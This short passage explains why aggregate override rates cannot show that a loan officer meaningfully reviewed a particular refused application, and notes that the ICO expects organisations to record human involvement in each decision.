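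Override rates describe how loan officers usually work, so they can't prove that an officer properly considered a particular application. If an applicant challenges a refusal, the lender will also need a record of who reviewed the file, what they considered and whether they could still have changed the result. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision.
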